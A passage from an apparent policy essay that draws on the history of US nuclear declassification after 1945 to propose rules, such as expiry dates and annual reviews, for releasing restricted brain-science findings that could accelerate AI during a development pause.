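### How nuclear information came out

American officials began facing the question of release in 1945. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes the rules for what could go into Smyth's public account of the bomb project. Information had to be useful to readers, and competent scientists had to know it already or be able to guess it. It also had to meet one of two conditions: it had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. A brain authority could use the same rediscovery test, asking whether a small team with public data and current AI systems could make the same discovery independently.

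That November the army asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a longer-term policy. His committee thought there were probably good reasons for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but that secrecy would badly weaken the country after perhaps twenty years. It sorted topics into those to release immediately, those to consider releasing and those to keep secret. One reason it accepted for releasing information was that others could easily obtain it through theory or minor experiments. The committee expected the importance of each reason to change as knowledge spread and international relations shifted.

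At first the army refused to release anything that the resulting guide did not specifically clear. After scientists objected, the army agreed to let expert reviewers use their judgement. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. This was a small part of the archive, but it shows that specialists with a clear guide could release a lot of information.

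Four senior reviewers had gone further in August 1946, writing that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". They thought even a year or two of secrecy was bad for the country. A cortical learning rule would also be a fact of nature. Germany's mistake about carbon shows that such secrets can sometimes last longer, but anyone planning to keep one for decades should expect to fail.

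### Four rules for release

The simplest rule is a fixed expiry date. Restricted Data has none, so it stays secret until officials act. With a fixed expiry, a brain finding would become public unless officials justified keeping it secret, which would counter their tendency to leave restrictions in place. If each group working on the problem rediscovers the finding at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that at least one has done so after two years is 63% with ten groups and 18% with two. Two years would be a reasonable starting point for a finding that cuts computation threefold. A finding that cuts it a hundredfold would be too dangerous to release on a fixed date during a pause, so officials should be able to renew the restriction if they give written reasons.

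Another rule would release a finding when somebody else publishes it. This seems fair to the original authors, but the release would also officially confirm the finding, which can tell readers more than the publication did. In March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told its reviewers that recent foreign publication was not enough to justify releasing information on certain topics. Suppose another laboratory publishes the stroke laboratory's equation without noticing its use in AI. The authority could let the original authors publish their biological results immediately, with the original submission date, but keep withholding the student's test. Once AI developers noticed the equation's use, there would be little reason to withhold the test.

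The authority should also review each restriction at least once a year. It could repeat the AI test, check whether inspectors have become better at finding hidden chips, and ask whether doctors need the finding more urgently. In the earlier example of ten groups sharing recordings, there was an even chance that the recordings were good enough to reveal the rule. After a year without a rediscovery, that chance would fall to about 27%, and after two years to about 12%. A secret that has lasted may therefore be likely to last longer. But this assumes the authority would hear about every rediscovery, and a company might keep one to itself.

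Releasing everything when the pause ends would give scientists a clear promise, but it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If the authority held five findings that each cut computation threefold, and their effects multiplied, the total cut would be 243-fold. Releasing them in stages before the pause ends would be safer, because inspectors could still lower the limits on training and chips to compensate. Automatic release should apply only if governments end the pause by agreement. If the pause collapsed, publishing the most powerful findings at once would speed up any race that followed.
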